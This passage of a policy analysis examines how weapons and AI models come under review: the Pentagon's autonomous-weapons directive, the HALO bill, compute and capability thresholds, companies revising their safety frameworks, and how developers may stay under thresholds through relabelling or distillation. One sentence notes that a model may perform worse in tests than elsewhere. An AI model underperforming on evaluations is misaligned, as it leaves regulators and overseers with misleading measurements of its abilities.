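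Scharre and Horowitz replied to Gubrud that the classification should depend on the decision the human makes, and that talking about machines "deciding" raises murky questions about intelligence and free will. They pointed out that a homing torpedo in the Second World War also found its target ship on its own. If such weapons are autonomous, militaries have used autonomous weapons for generations.

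Gubrud would accept that consequence. He proposes calling a weapon autonomous if it completes an attack without further human intervention, and then listing the types a treaty should allow. His test is easier for an outsider to apply because it depends on what the weapon does after launch, not on what the crew intended. But as a trigger for the Pentagon's review, it would cover a large share of guided missiles, and the three officials would need a long list of exemptions to keep the workload manageable.

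One weakness of the Pentagon's reading is that it makes the semi-autonomous label depend partly on how well the weapon performs. A person also picked the target for the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s, which Work classes as autonomous. The crew fired it at an enemy ship using a bearing and an estimated range, and it searched only if the ship had moved. The newer missile seems to count as semi-autonomous because it is more likely to recognise the right ship. That is reasonable, since choosing a target means little if the weapon can't tell it from nearby ships.

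Upgrades to a missile also affect how much the crew's choice determines. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) gives the first variant's range as 200 to 300 miles and the newest variant's as about 1,000. If, for illustration, the missile flies at 550 miles per hour and the target ship sails at 35, the ship could travel about 13 to 19 miles during a full-range flight by the first variant and about 64 miles during one by the newest.

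| | 250-mile flight | 1,000-mile flight |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 minutes | 109 minutes |
| How far the ship could have moved | 16 miles | 64 miles |
| Area in which it could be | About 800 square miles | About 12,700 square miles |

If the missile has to fly four times as far, it might have to search sixteen times the area, among many more ships that nobody selected. The newest variant can exchange data with satellites, so a new sighting could shrink the search area again while the link works. If the link fails, the missile has to rely on its own software to distinguish its target from other ships. The crew's decision and the label based on it would be the same whether or not the link works.

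### The wider definition in the HALO bill

On 8 June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would make this sort of classification much harder to defend. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO bill, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention by a human operator or communication with one. The directive's wording is "select and engage". The change from "and" to "or" probably matters more than the extra verb, because a missile that flies on alone to a ship the crew chose engages a target even if it doesn't select one.

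The bill would also limit the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons to those "without capability" to function autonomously, whatever their designers intended. Its list of semi-autonomous weapons omits the directive's clause on homing missiles that lock on after launch.

| System using AI | Directive of January 2023 | HALO bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that locks on after launch to a ship the crew chose | Exempt as semi-autonomous, if procedures make other targets unlikely to be in view | Probably needs review |
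| Munition that could hunt for tanks, though its manual forbids it | Exempt if it has no intended autonomous mode | Needs review |
| Munition designed to search an area for one model of tank | Needs review | Needs review |
| Supervised interceptor defending a crewed ship against a missile salvo | Exempt | Exempt in most cases, with an exception for populated areas |
| Software that only identifies possible targets | Not covered, if it is not a weapon system | Exempt, if that is its sole purpose and outcome |

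The bill's definitions conflict. It still counts weapons that identify potential targets by themselves as semi-autonomous, but its other definition makes them autonomous because of that same ability. Read literally, the bill would exempt very few modern semi-autonomous weapons. Pentagon lawyers would have to read the definition of autonomous weapons more narrowly, and developers would have a new ambiguity to exploit.

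The exemption for identification software is another weak point. A contractor could sell the software and the munition separately, and argue that the software's sole purpose is to identify. The exemption also requires identification to be the sole "outcome", which should defeat that argument if the software's results go straight to the munition. It is less clear whether the exemption applies if an officer confirms each result first. Under the bill, testing "may include" a check on whether operators have enough time to reject a recommendation, but the Pentagon could skip that check.

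Even so, the bill would make relabelling more difficult. An engineer can establish what a munition is able to do by examining its software, but has to infer its intended use from documents that the service wrote. The bill would also make the review queue much longer by adding missiles that the military has used for decades.

### When staying under the line pays

A simple model explains which developers are likely to avoid a review. Suppose a product is worth *V* to its developer at its best size, and *U* if the developer keeps it just under the line. The review costs *R*, including delay. The developer stays under the line if

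*V* − *U* < *R*

Suppose an AI model is worth 100 at its most valuable size and a review costs 5, leaving the developer with 95. If a version just under the threshold is worth 97, the developer will build that one, because it gives up 3 to save 5. If the smaller version is worth only 80, the developer will build the larger one and accept the review, because staying under the threshold would give up 20 to save 5.

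Developers who shrink their models to stay under the threshold are mostly those who would otherwise have ended up slightly above it. A company that wants a model ten times the threshold size won't shrink it by nine-tenths to avoid some paperwork. This is fairly reassuring if danger rises steadily with size, but models just below the threshold will be almost as capable as those just above it.

A developer that relabels its model keeps the full product and loses money only if it is caught. With a penalty of 20 and a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected cost is 2. A developer that cared only about money would therefore prefer a false description to either the review, which costs 5, or the smaller model, which costs 3.

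The model leaves out any benefit from the review. If customers would pay 3 more for an AI system that an official body had examined, the reviewed system would be worth 98, and the developer would choose review over staying under the threshold, which is worth 97.

#### French firms with 49 employees

Economists have measured this behaviour in France, where many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. These firms must set up a works council, for example, and face more obligations when dismissing several people. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied administrative records on firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, so the economists looked for a break at 50 employees.

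In one year's data on manufacturers, the number of firms fell from roughly 400 with 49 employees to only about 160 with 50. On a smooth curve, the two numbers would differ by a few per cent. Economists used a model of how firms choose their size to estimate that the rules that apply from 50 employees cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

Some of those firms may have been larger than they claimed. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared the headcounts that firms declared with counts based on payroll records. The cluster at 49 was much weaker in the payroll records. Apparently, many of the firms that seemed to have stayed small had misreported their size, and a regulator who saw only the declared figures could not have identified them.

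The French data are strong evidence that a sharp size threshold changes behaviour, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for AI. France has thousands of firms near 50 employees, while only a handful of companies train models near the legal compute thresholds. A cluster just below the line might consist of two models, too few to show that developers were avoiding it. French firms also bear the cost of crossing the threshold every year, whereas an AI model might be reviewed only once.

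### How AI models end up below a compute threshold

An AI developer can keep a model under a compute threshold without giving up much ability. One method is distillation, in which the developer trains a smaller "student" model on worked answers that only a far larger "teacher" model could produce.

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, above every legal threshold, and the teacher uses 400 billion parameters for each token. It writes a trillion tokens of worked answers for the student. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the answers cost

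2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

If training the student takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 4.4 × 10^24, less than half the European threshold. That total includes the compute used to write the answers, as the EU AI Act's recitals recommend. It does not include the teacher's training, though much of the student's ability depends on it.

Most developers distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, so a low compute figure is usually a side effect rather than an attempt at evasion. The regulator still misses the student. The problem is less serious if the same company has already tested the teacher, since the student will seldom be more dangerous. It is worse if a different company trained the student on answers from someone else's model.

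Developers and users can also improve a model's results by using more computation after training. A model can reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, a plain answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^13 operations. A hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each take 8 × 10^16, a thousand times as many, and may solve a problem that the plain answer got wrong. But this is less than a forty-millionth of the 3.6 × 10^24 operations used in training, and none of it counts toward the threshold. The same trained model can therefore be mediocre or excellent at a task, depending on how much computation a customer pays for.

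Distillation and repeated attempts both weaken the link between training compute and ability, especially for models just below a compute threshold, where regulators look least. A capability threshold would cover a distilled model and, if testers used enough compute on each answer, a model that improves with more attempts. But a capability threshold depends on tests, and a model may perform worse in a test than it can elsewhere.

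### When a company moves its own threshold

Under a company safety framework, a developer's easiest option may be to change the threshold, which it can do without shrinking the model or misdescribing it. Anthropic's July 2026 revision of its threshold for automated research is an awkward case because it came just as the company's models were approaching that threshold.

Anthropic's later conduct suggests that it didn't move the threshold to avoid crossing it, and that conduct is better evidence than the timing, which would look suspicious on its own. In November, the company volunteered, based on a forecast, that it had crossed the new threshold. It would hardly have done so if it had made the change to escape the old one.

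Companies can also change which dangers they test for. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had a category for persuasion, but the April 2025 version dropped it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. A model that is unusually good at manipulation could therefore trigger extra precautions at Google DeepMind while meeting no threshold at OpenAI. OpenAI argued that other policies were a better way to handle persuasion, which may be right, but its framework no longer requires measuring that ability.

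A developer can also leave the threshold where it is and weaken the requirements for crossing it. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model under its "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. In the avoidance model, this lowered *R*. OpenAI's 2025 framework goes further by letting the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

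The Pentagon also changes its thresholds. Besides adding the new exemption for defending uncrewed vessels, the 2023 revision redefined target selection from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, as the 2012 text had it, to the "identification" of a target for engagement. Because software routinely identifies things, the new wording could arguably classify more weapons as autonomous. Human Rights Watch called some of the changes to definitions problematic and complained that key terms were still ambiguous.

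Managers of a missile programme who want the directive changed have to persuade the Deputy Secretary of Defense's office to rewrite it, and the new text will apply to every other programme as well. But an AI company can revise its own framework while a model is waiting for release. As a simple safeguard, the company could judge each model under the version in force when its training began and publish the result under the new version beside it. Readers could then see whether the revision had changed the result.

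### Remedies and their costs

Using several triggers can make review harder to avoid, because a developer that can cheaply stay below one threshold may find it expensive to stay below two. In the earlier example, keeping training compute below the line cost the developer 3. If staying below a capability threshold as well would cost another 10, the total of 13 exceeds the review's cost of 5, and the developer will accept the review. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), takes this approach by letting the Secretary of Defense designate a frontier model that the Pentagon uses because of its "scale, capability, operational use, or potential for misuse".

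Using more than one trigger leads to more unnecessary reviews. If two independent triggers each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, together they will flag 19%. Broad wording such as "potential for misuse" also makes it hard for a developer to know in advance whether its model will need review, and that predictability is one of the main advantages of a compute threshold.

**Outside classification.** The Pentagon could require the services to send every borderline weapon to its working group and make the group's decision binding. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, on the grounds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon is in use. An early check would also come before the service and the contractor had invested much in a particular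 classification.

Gillibrand's bill would make the decision only partly independent. The Secretary would make it instead of the AI company, but the Secretary also runs the department that wants to use the model. A fully independent body would need engineers with security clearances and access to unfinished designs, and waiting for its decisions would slow programmes down.

Random audits would be cheaper. The Pentagon already calls for written exemptions, so an inspector could pull one in ten and examine the weapon behind it. To cancel the expected gain from a false label, the penalty would then have to be at least ten times what the label saves the developer, and more if the inspector missed some false labels. For a military programme, the penalty might be losing a year's funding, which officials may be reluctant to impose on a weapon they want.

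Legislators can write rules against the forms of avoidance they foresee. California's SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a company can't get under the $500 million threshold by splitting in two. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The HALO bill refers to a weapon's capability, so a contractor can't avoid it by writing a manual that calls for cautious use.

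Such clauses tend to create new thresholds that developers can stay under, for example by holding a distillation budget at $4.9 million. Legislators can respond with a general rule that disregards any arrangement made mainly to avoid review, as many tax codes do, but then officials have to prove a motive. A company that avoided review by distilling a model would have a good defence if it did so to save on electricity. An honest company might also pay for legal advice on a model that nobody would have questioned.

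**Lighter initial requirements.** Regulators can also reduce the incentive to stay under a threshold. Suppose that crossing it at first requires only a notice and a short set of tests, at a cost of 1, and that only models with worrying results later face the full review. If it expected to pass the tests, the developer with a model worth 100 would then keep 99 by crossing, compared with 97 by staying under. A developer that expected to fail would still have a reason to stay under, even though regulators would most want to review its model.

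## What it means when a review is rarely used

Few weapons will go through the Pentagon's senior review if weapons makers can easily stay outside it, or if hardly anyone is building a weapon that needs it. The public record starts in 2019 with a clear count of zero reviews and has become less informative since.

### From "none" to "no comment"

In early 2019 the US Army asked companies for ideas for a targeting system called ATLAS, and headlines about killing machines followed. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) asked whether secret programmes might already include lethal AI under a waiver of the review. Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith answered that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review".

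Three weeks later, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2019) reported the same result, stating that the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons and "therefore" none had gone through the review. The "therefore" suggests that the researchers inferred this from the lack of development and did not check review records. The Congressional Research Service (2020) repeated the finding that December.

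Later editions of the same document are worded more cautiously. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) states that no weapon "is known to have gone through" the review. The *Defense Primer* (2023) drops that sentence but still states that the United States has no lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. By March 2026 that statement was gone too, and the *Defense Primer* (2026) reports only that senior officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether the country has developed such weapons or is developing them.

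By 2023 the Pentagon had stopped answering questions about whether the review was being used. On 30 January, five days after the new directive took effect, campaigners asked an official whether any weapon had gone through the review under the old one. Human Rights Watch reports that he said he could not comment "on individual weapons systems". He could have given a number without naming a weapon. That November a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, according to Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*.

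The best public hint that the count is no longer zero is still a remark from August 2023, when a senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop "We have started that process" and added that the details were "not unclassified". The expert may have meant that a weapon was under review, or only that the new working group had begun its work.

| Answer | Example | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The Pentagon in 2019 | No weapon had been sent to the review, if the spokesperson was right |
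| None known | The Congressional Research Service in 2022 | No review was public, but a secret one could have taken place |
| Not disclosed | The Pentagon since 2023 | The number could be zero or twenty |

The change from "none" to "not disclosed" suggests that reviews began in between, but doesn't prove it. If the department answered "none" whenever that was true, its first refusal to answer would reveal that a review had taken place, so it makes sense to refuse every time, even when there have been no reviews. Officials may also like the uncertainty. Robert Work, when he was Deputy Secretary of Defense, said he wanted adversaries "to wonder what's behind the black curtain".

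### What Congress has asked to be told

Congress responded with three reporting requirements, each in the annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

| Law | What the Pentagon must tell the defence committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive, and the reasons for it | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons that it has approved, waived, refused or is still reviewing | Yearly, from 31 December 2025 to 31 December 2029 |
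| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Each waiver, with its rationale, the weapon it covers and how long it should last | Within 30 days |

The yearly lists are the most useful of these for finding out how often the review is used. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* required the first report to cover "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary", so that report should show whether the 2019 figure of zero was right and what happened afterwards. The Pentagon must also give the dates of approvals and waivers. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* added legal reviews to the lists.

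It is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered the first report. Three months after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service described the requirement without mentioning that anyone had met it. That is weak evidence of a missed deadline, because committees receive many reports that they never publish. The reports must be unclassified, as DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* noted in December 2024, but the Pentagon may put the sensitive parts in a classified annex, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish the rest. In July 2026 Just Security still knew of no official statement on whether the United States had deployed offensive autonomous weapons, so if the report exists, it hasn't reached the public debate.

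Basumallik and colleagues warn that long-running waivers might also drop off the lists, since each report after the first covers only the time since the last one. A five-year waiver issued in early 2026 would appear in that year's report and then perhaps never again. They suggest requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond its expected end, and to report regularly on waivers with no end date.

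The other gap matters more for judging the review. The law does not require reports on weapons that the military services exempted or classed as semi-autonomous, so Congress will learn how many weapons reached the three senior officials or received a waiver, but not how many were never reviewed because someone decided the rule didn't apply.

### What a zero can prove

The 2019 statement does allow a small calculation. Suppose that weapons come up for senior review at random, at a steady average rate of *λ* a year. The probability that none comes up in *T* years is

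*e*^(−*λT*)

This probability falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3. So if nobody has seen a review in *T* years, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*T*. For seven years with none seen, the limit is 3/7, or 0.43 a year, which is one review every two years and four months. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one review in that time would have been more than 95%.

Seven years is a round figure. Smith spoke about 6.3 years after the Pentagon issued the directive, which gives a limit of 0.48. The Congressional Research Service's finding of December 2020 extends the period with a count of zero to eight years and lowers the limit to 0.37. The limit can't be lowered further after that, because "none known" and "no comment" don't establish a count of zero.

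Eight years without a review are compatible with a process that would normally handle a weapon about every three years. That estimate assumes a steady rate, which is doubtful. Weapons take years to reach formal development, and far fewer people could build a good target recogniser in 2013 than in 2020, so an early lack of reviews is a poor guide to later years.

What the zero can't show is how many weapons should have gone through the review. The rate of reviews depends on how often a weapon needs one and on how likely such a weapon is to get there:

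reviews per year = weapons needing review per year × share that reach it

The calculation limits only the number of weapons that need a review each year multiplied by the share that get one. If every weapon that needs a review gets one, at most 0.43 a year needed it. If only one in ten does, because the services mislabelled, waived or abandoned the rest, as many as 4.3 a year may have needed it, or 30 in seven years. The Pentagon would have given the same answer in 2019 whether the rule was working perfectly or was badly broken.

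The reviewers' strictness also can't be judged from this record, because by 2019 they had neither approved nor refused any weapon.

### Why so few weapons may have reached the review

#### Few eligible weapons

Perhaps hardly anyone was building a weapon that needed the review. The reporter who obtained the 2019 statement wrote that every officer and official he had spoken to on the subject over at least eight years wanted AI to help people, not replace them. In his view, the real barrier was that the military didn't want such weapons.

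Timing would also have kept the number of reviews down, since none is due before formal development. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* reported in 2023 that even the most advanced autonomous programmes, such as the Air Force's drone wingmen and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experiments, a stage that can last years.

This explanation was good in 2019 but gets weaker every year. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, though officials stressed that not all of them were autonomous weapons. Bajak found that few scientists, industry experts or Pentagon officials disputed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Officials had long said that the country might have to develop them if its competitors did. Ukrainian intelligence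 believes that Russia deployed one, the V2U, in February 2025.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced a new headquarters for military drones in September 2026, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's name doesn't prove that more weapons need review, because a drone command can fly drones whose operators pick every target.

General-purpose AI models don't seem to have added any cases so far. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the Pentagon was neither doing this nor discussing it.

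#### Exemptions

The military has fielded plenty of weapons that can fire by themselves but didn't need the three signatures, because they qualified as supervised defences against equipment. Scores of Navy ships carry one such weapon, the Aegis system, and in 2019 the Army was starting to field active protection systems, small missile defences that fit on a tank. So the military was still adding autonomy when the number of reviews was zero.

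The 2023 rewrite probably reduced the number of reviews further, by exempting supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depended heavily on the word "defending". He imagined a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval, provided that it didn't target people. A lawyer might object that a robot sent towards the tanks on purpose is attacking.

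Exemptions are the best documented explanation for the low number of reviews, since specific exempt weapons can be named. The drafters meant to exempt ship defences, so the exemptions aren't loopholes, and the low number is partly what they wanted.

#### Waivers

The count would also leave out any weapon that had received a waiver, since Smith said that no weapon had been "required" to undergo the review, and a weapon with a waiver isn't required to. In 2019 Breaking Defense took her answer to rule out secret waivers. In 2023 it thought the answer could mean either that no programme had triggered the review or that any programme that did had received a waiver.

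The second reading is possible, but little evidence supports it, as the outlet did not identify any weapon that had skipped the review in this way. It is at least the easiest explanation to check from now on, because Congress should hear of each new waiver within a month.

#### Deterrence

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote for CSIS in 2022 that nobody had attempted the review because it was so difficult. Under the old text, the country's highest-ranking officer and two under secretaries had to certify that a weapon met 11 requirements, each needing considerable evidence. Allen called the lack of attempts "perhaps the strongest proof" of the review's rigour.

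Rare use is weak proof that a review is difficult, because even an easy review would go unused if nobody had a weapon to submit. War on the Rocks describes the reviews as using "a simple checklist" based on existing rules, which is hard to reconcile with Allen's account. Both could be fair if the questions are simple but the evidence needed to answer them is hard to produce.

Scharre told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the policy was like a stop sign, where a driver halts, looks and goes on. But confusion about where to start under the 2012 text may have been part of what kept programs from seeking review at all.

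If an unclear procedure was preventing reviews, reviews should have followed once the 2023 text explained the procedure. The expert's remark in August of that year fits this prediction, but it would fit equally well if more weapons needed a review by then.

#### Misunderstanding

The mistaken belief that a person must approve each attack could also have reduced the number of reviews. General Mike Murray, the four-star general whom Allen quotes, led Army Futures Command, which plans the Army's future weapons. When the head of such an organisation thinks a kind of weapon is forbidden, his staff are unlikely to propose one.

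Colonel Pelini's drone defences were exempt from senior review, so correcting his mistake might have produced more autonomous weapons but no more reviews. There is good evidence that people misread the policy, but no public case of a misreading that kept a weapon from going to the three officials.

#### Telling them apart

The small number of eligible weapons and the broad exemptions are together enough to explain why no weapon went through the review up to 2019, but they don't rule out the other explanations. The review may have caused the shortage of eligible weapons, if engineers designed something else because they feared the review or thought it was a ban. Only internal Pentagon records could tell these explanations apart, and the reports to Congress cover very few of those records.

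| Explanation | Records that would test it | Must Congress receive them? |
|---|---|---|
| Few eligible weapons | Designs of all weapons able to select targets | No |
| Exemptions | The services' written exemptions | No |
| Waivers | Each waiver and its reasons | Yes |
| Deterrence | Proposals that staff dropped or redesigned to avoid review | No |
| Misunderstanding | The advice that developers received about the policy | No |

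### How often the AI triggers apply

Compute thresholds have the opposite problem of being crossed often. When European negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the European Commission named one model above it, OpenAI's GPT-4, and one probably above it, Google DeepMind's Gemini. By June 2025, 27 months after GPT-4's release, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30. That is an average of about 13 a year, some 30 times the highest rate of senior reviews consistent with seven years in which none were recorded.

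Forecasters expect the number of models above 10^25 FLOP to grow faster. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning predicted with 90% confidence that there would be between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Starting from 30 in mid-2025, reaching the low figure would take about 21 new models a year, and reaching the high figure about 79. Even the lower rate is more than 50% faster than the pace until then.

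For the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use, the same forecast gave a range of 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was already above that line, and projected about ten such models by 2026. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders can check that projection only roughly, though the reports that California's law requires should help.

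Companies have declared capability thresholds met less often, but still far more often than the Pentagon has announced a review. The main cases since 2025 include these:

| Date | Company and model | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Chemical and biological weapons | The company could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | "High" in biology | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
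| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | "High" in cybersecurity | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | Automated research | A forecast |

The companies did not wait for a conclusive test in any of these cases. That is to their credit, but it means the number of declarations depends on how cautious a company is as well as on what its models can do, so two companies with identical models could have different counts.

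A threshold also becomes less selective once the first model has crossed it. Weeks after treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, OpenAI did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5. This makes sense, as a stronger successor is unlikely to be less capable in biology. But a trigger that applies to every new flagship model no longer helps to decide which ones deserve special attention.

### Too few cases and too many

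Officials don't learn how to hold a review if they never hold one. In December 2020 the Pentagon was reportedly developing a handbook to guide senior leaders through the process, and it was reportedly still doing so in November 2022, ten years after the directive appeared. Without cases to review, the Pentagon didn't learn which instructions those leaders needed.

The directive's vague terms make this worse. Courts gradually give meaning to a word like "reasonable" by deciding disputes, and later judges can read the earlier decisions. The three officials might do the same for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but only if weapons reach them and someone keeps a record of their decisions. Under secretaries usually stay for a few years, so at one review every two years and four months, many would leave after seeing one or two, and no one at the first would have done one before.

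The working group the Pentagon set up in 2023 is a partial remedy, since its members can gain experience from developers' questions even if no weapon goes on to review. Kallenborn thought the group useful but said much would depend on its members. Officials could also rehearse by applying the review's questions to the Patriot missile system as it was before it hit friendly aircraft in 2003, and checking whether the answers would have exposed the fault.

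The Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. If the repository included exempt weapons, reviewers could also learn from the many autonomous systems they never review.

Many years without a review should also prompt someone to check the exemptions, and the sample can be small. If an inspector picked 29 written exemptions at random and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that less than about 10% of all exemptions were wrong. Finding a few mistakes would be far more informative than another year without a review.

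A regulator with too many cases may be unable to study each one properly. Suppose a senior official needs 20 hours to study one AI model. Thirteen models a year would take 260 hours, which is manageable alongside other work. Seventy-nine would take 1,580 hours, most of a working year. The official would then have to delegate the reading or skim it, and approval would mean only that a form was complete. Developers would learn what the form required and supply it.

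Existing AI laws avoid this bottleneck because they don't require an official to approve a model before release. But the reports they require can still become routine, with each one copied from the last and nobody reading closely enough to notice what changed.

Raising the compute threshold from time to time would keep the number of cases down. Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. That is about the right number for a small expert staff, who would see enough cases to build up experience without having too many to read.

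A moving threshold has its own drawbacks. A developer couldn't be sure in advance whether its model would need a review, because a competitor might finish a much larger model first. And a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would no longer qualify for review once the leading developers had built larger ones, though it would be just as dangerous.

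## What reviewers check when there is no technical pass mark

When a weapon reaches the senior review, the three officials have no set error rate to compare it with. They have to interpret phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", a "sufficient standard" of testing and "acceptable levels" of risk.

### Facts and opinions in the criteria

Reviewers can settle a few of the Department of Defense's criteria by observation alone. They can check whether the lawyers have completed their review, and they can watch a trained operator try to deactivate the weapon. Most of the other criteria combine a fact with an opinion about that fact.

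| Subject | What reviewers can check | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | What the operator sees, and whether the operator can call off an attack | Whether that is an "appropriate" level for this weapon |
| Testing | Which tests the engineers ran, and the results | Whether the tests were realistic and thorough enough |
| Failures | How many failures occurred, and of what kind | Whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" |
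| Reprogramming | How many hours a correction took | Whether that counts as "sufficient rapidity" |
| Controls | Whether each function has an off procedure | Whether operators find it "readily understandable" |
| Law | Whether the legal review is complete | Little, since the lawyers have already made the judgment |

Before formal development, reviewers check that the test plans are "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so a weapon with a large warhead should face harder tests than one with a small charge. That is sensible, but the directive doesn't set a test standard for any level of consequences, so nobody can work out from it how hard the tests for a given warhead should be.

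The word "minimise" is also looser than it seems. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and expressly not as achieving the lowest possible risk. That is reasonable, because the lowest-risk weapon would be one that never fires. But the definition lets reviewers accept more risk from a more useful weapon without specifying how much more.

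Even counting failures takes some judgment. Suppose a missile destroys the enemy radar it was aimed at, and the blast brings down the clinic next door. The 2012 definition of an unintended engagement covered force "resulting in damage" to things nobody meant to target, while the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the clinic would no longer count as an unintended engagement, but a Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The full definition still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so the clinic probably would count if the damage was excessive. Human Rights Watch leaves those words out of its quotation. A tester would then have to know how much damage is excessive before recording the result.

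### The missing thresholds

The directive does make the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who give approval before formal development, responsible for overseeing the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons.

This instruction is weak because the thresholds appear in a passage about research priorities, next to new test methods, and have no deadline. Under another paragraph, the same official is to provide "concrete, testable requirements", but only for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For the AI parts, the under secretary and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer are to write testable requirements based on the department's ethical principles. Those could include accuracy, since reliability is one of the principles, but the directive doesn't require it.

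The Pentagon does not seem to have published any such thresholds in almost four years. Classified ones may exist, but its test offices have since issued several public documents on AI and autonomy that describe methods in detail and leave the figures to each programme. The offices would probably have cited a department-wide minimum if one existed.

### What the test guidance supplies

The most binding of these documents is a Department of Defense manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how, according to slides on the Pentagon's test policy from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre.

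The manual's best safeguard is an independent set of test data that the developers never see. Developers train a model on one set of examples, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The testers' own set must have no examples in common with these, and it includes unfamiliar situations and allows for faulty inputs. Without such a set, a target recogniser might do well for the wrong reason. For example, if all the tanks in the shared pictures stood on sand, the program could have learned to recognise sand rather than tanks.

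Developers repeat training until the model "reaches the required performance metrics", which come from the programme's own requirements. So a weapon may well have a numerical pass mark, but the organisation that wants the weapon plays a large part in setting it. Two programmes could set very different pass marks for the same task, and the directive doesn't require anyone to compare them.

The manual focuses on models trained with labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The directive has no such exclusion, so a weapon built around a language model could reach senior review with no operational test manual that covers its main component.

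According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), requirements for how autonomous systems should behave are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". Poor requirements matter more here than for a crewed weapon, because removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety to the designers, developers and testers. The guidebook's recommended remedies include tests by people trying to fool the system and "runtime assurance", in which a simpler, trusted program monitors the autonomous one and takes over if it leaves safe limits. The guidebook is not binding, and it doesn't cover software that only advises people, such as a program that recommends targets to an officer. The Pentagon has a separate guidebook for AI in general, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled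 Systems Guidebook* (2025).

There is a good reason for the lack of a common figure. CNAS (2025) recommends adjusting metrics during a project because technical scores may not match performance in operations. An image recogniser that improves from 95% to 97% accuracy on a set of photographs may be no better in battle if all the extra correct answers came from easy pictures.

### What the auditors found in October 2026

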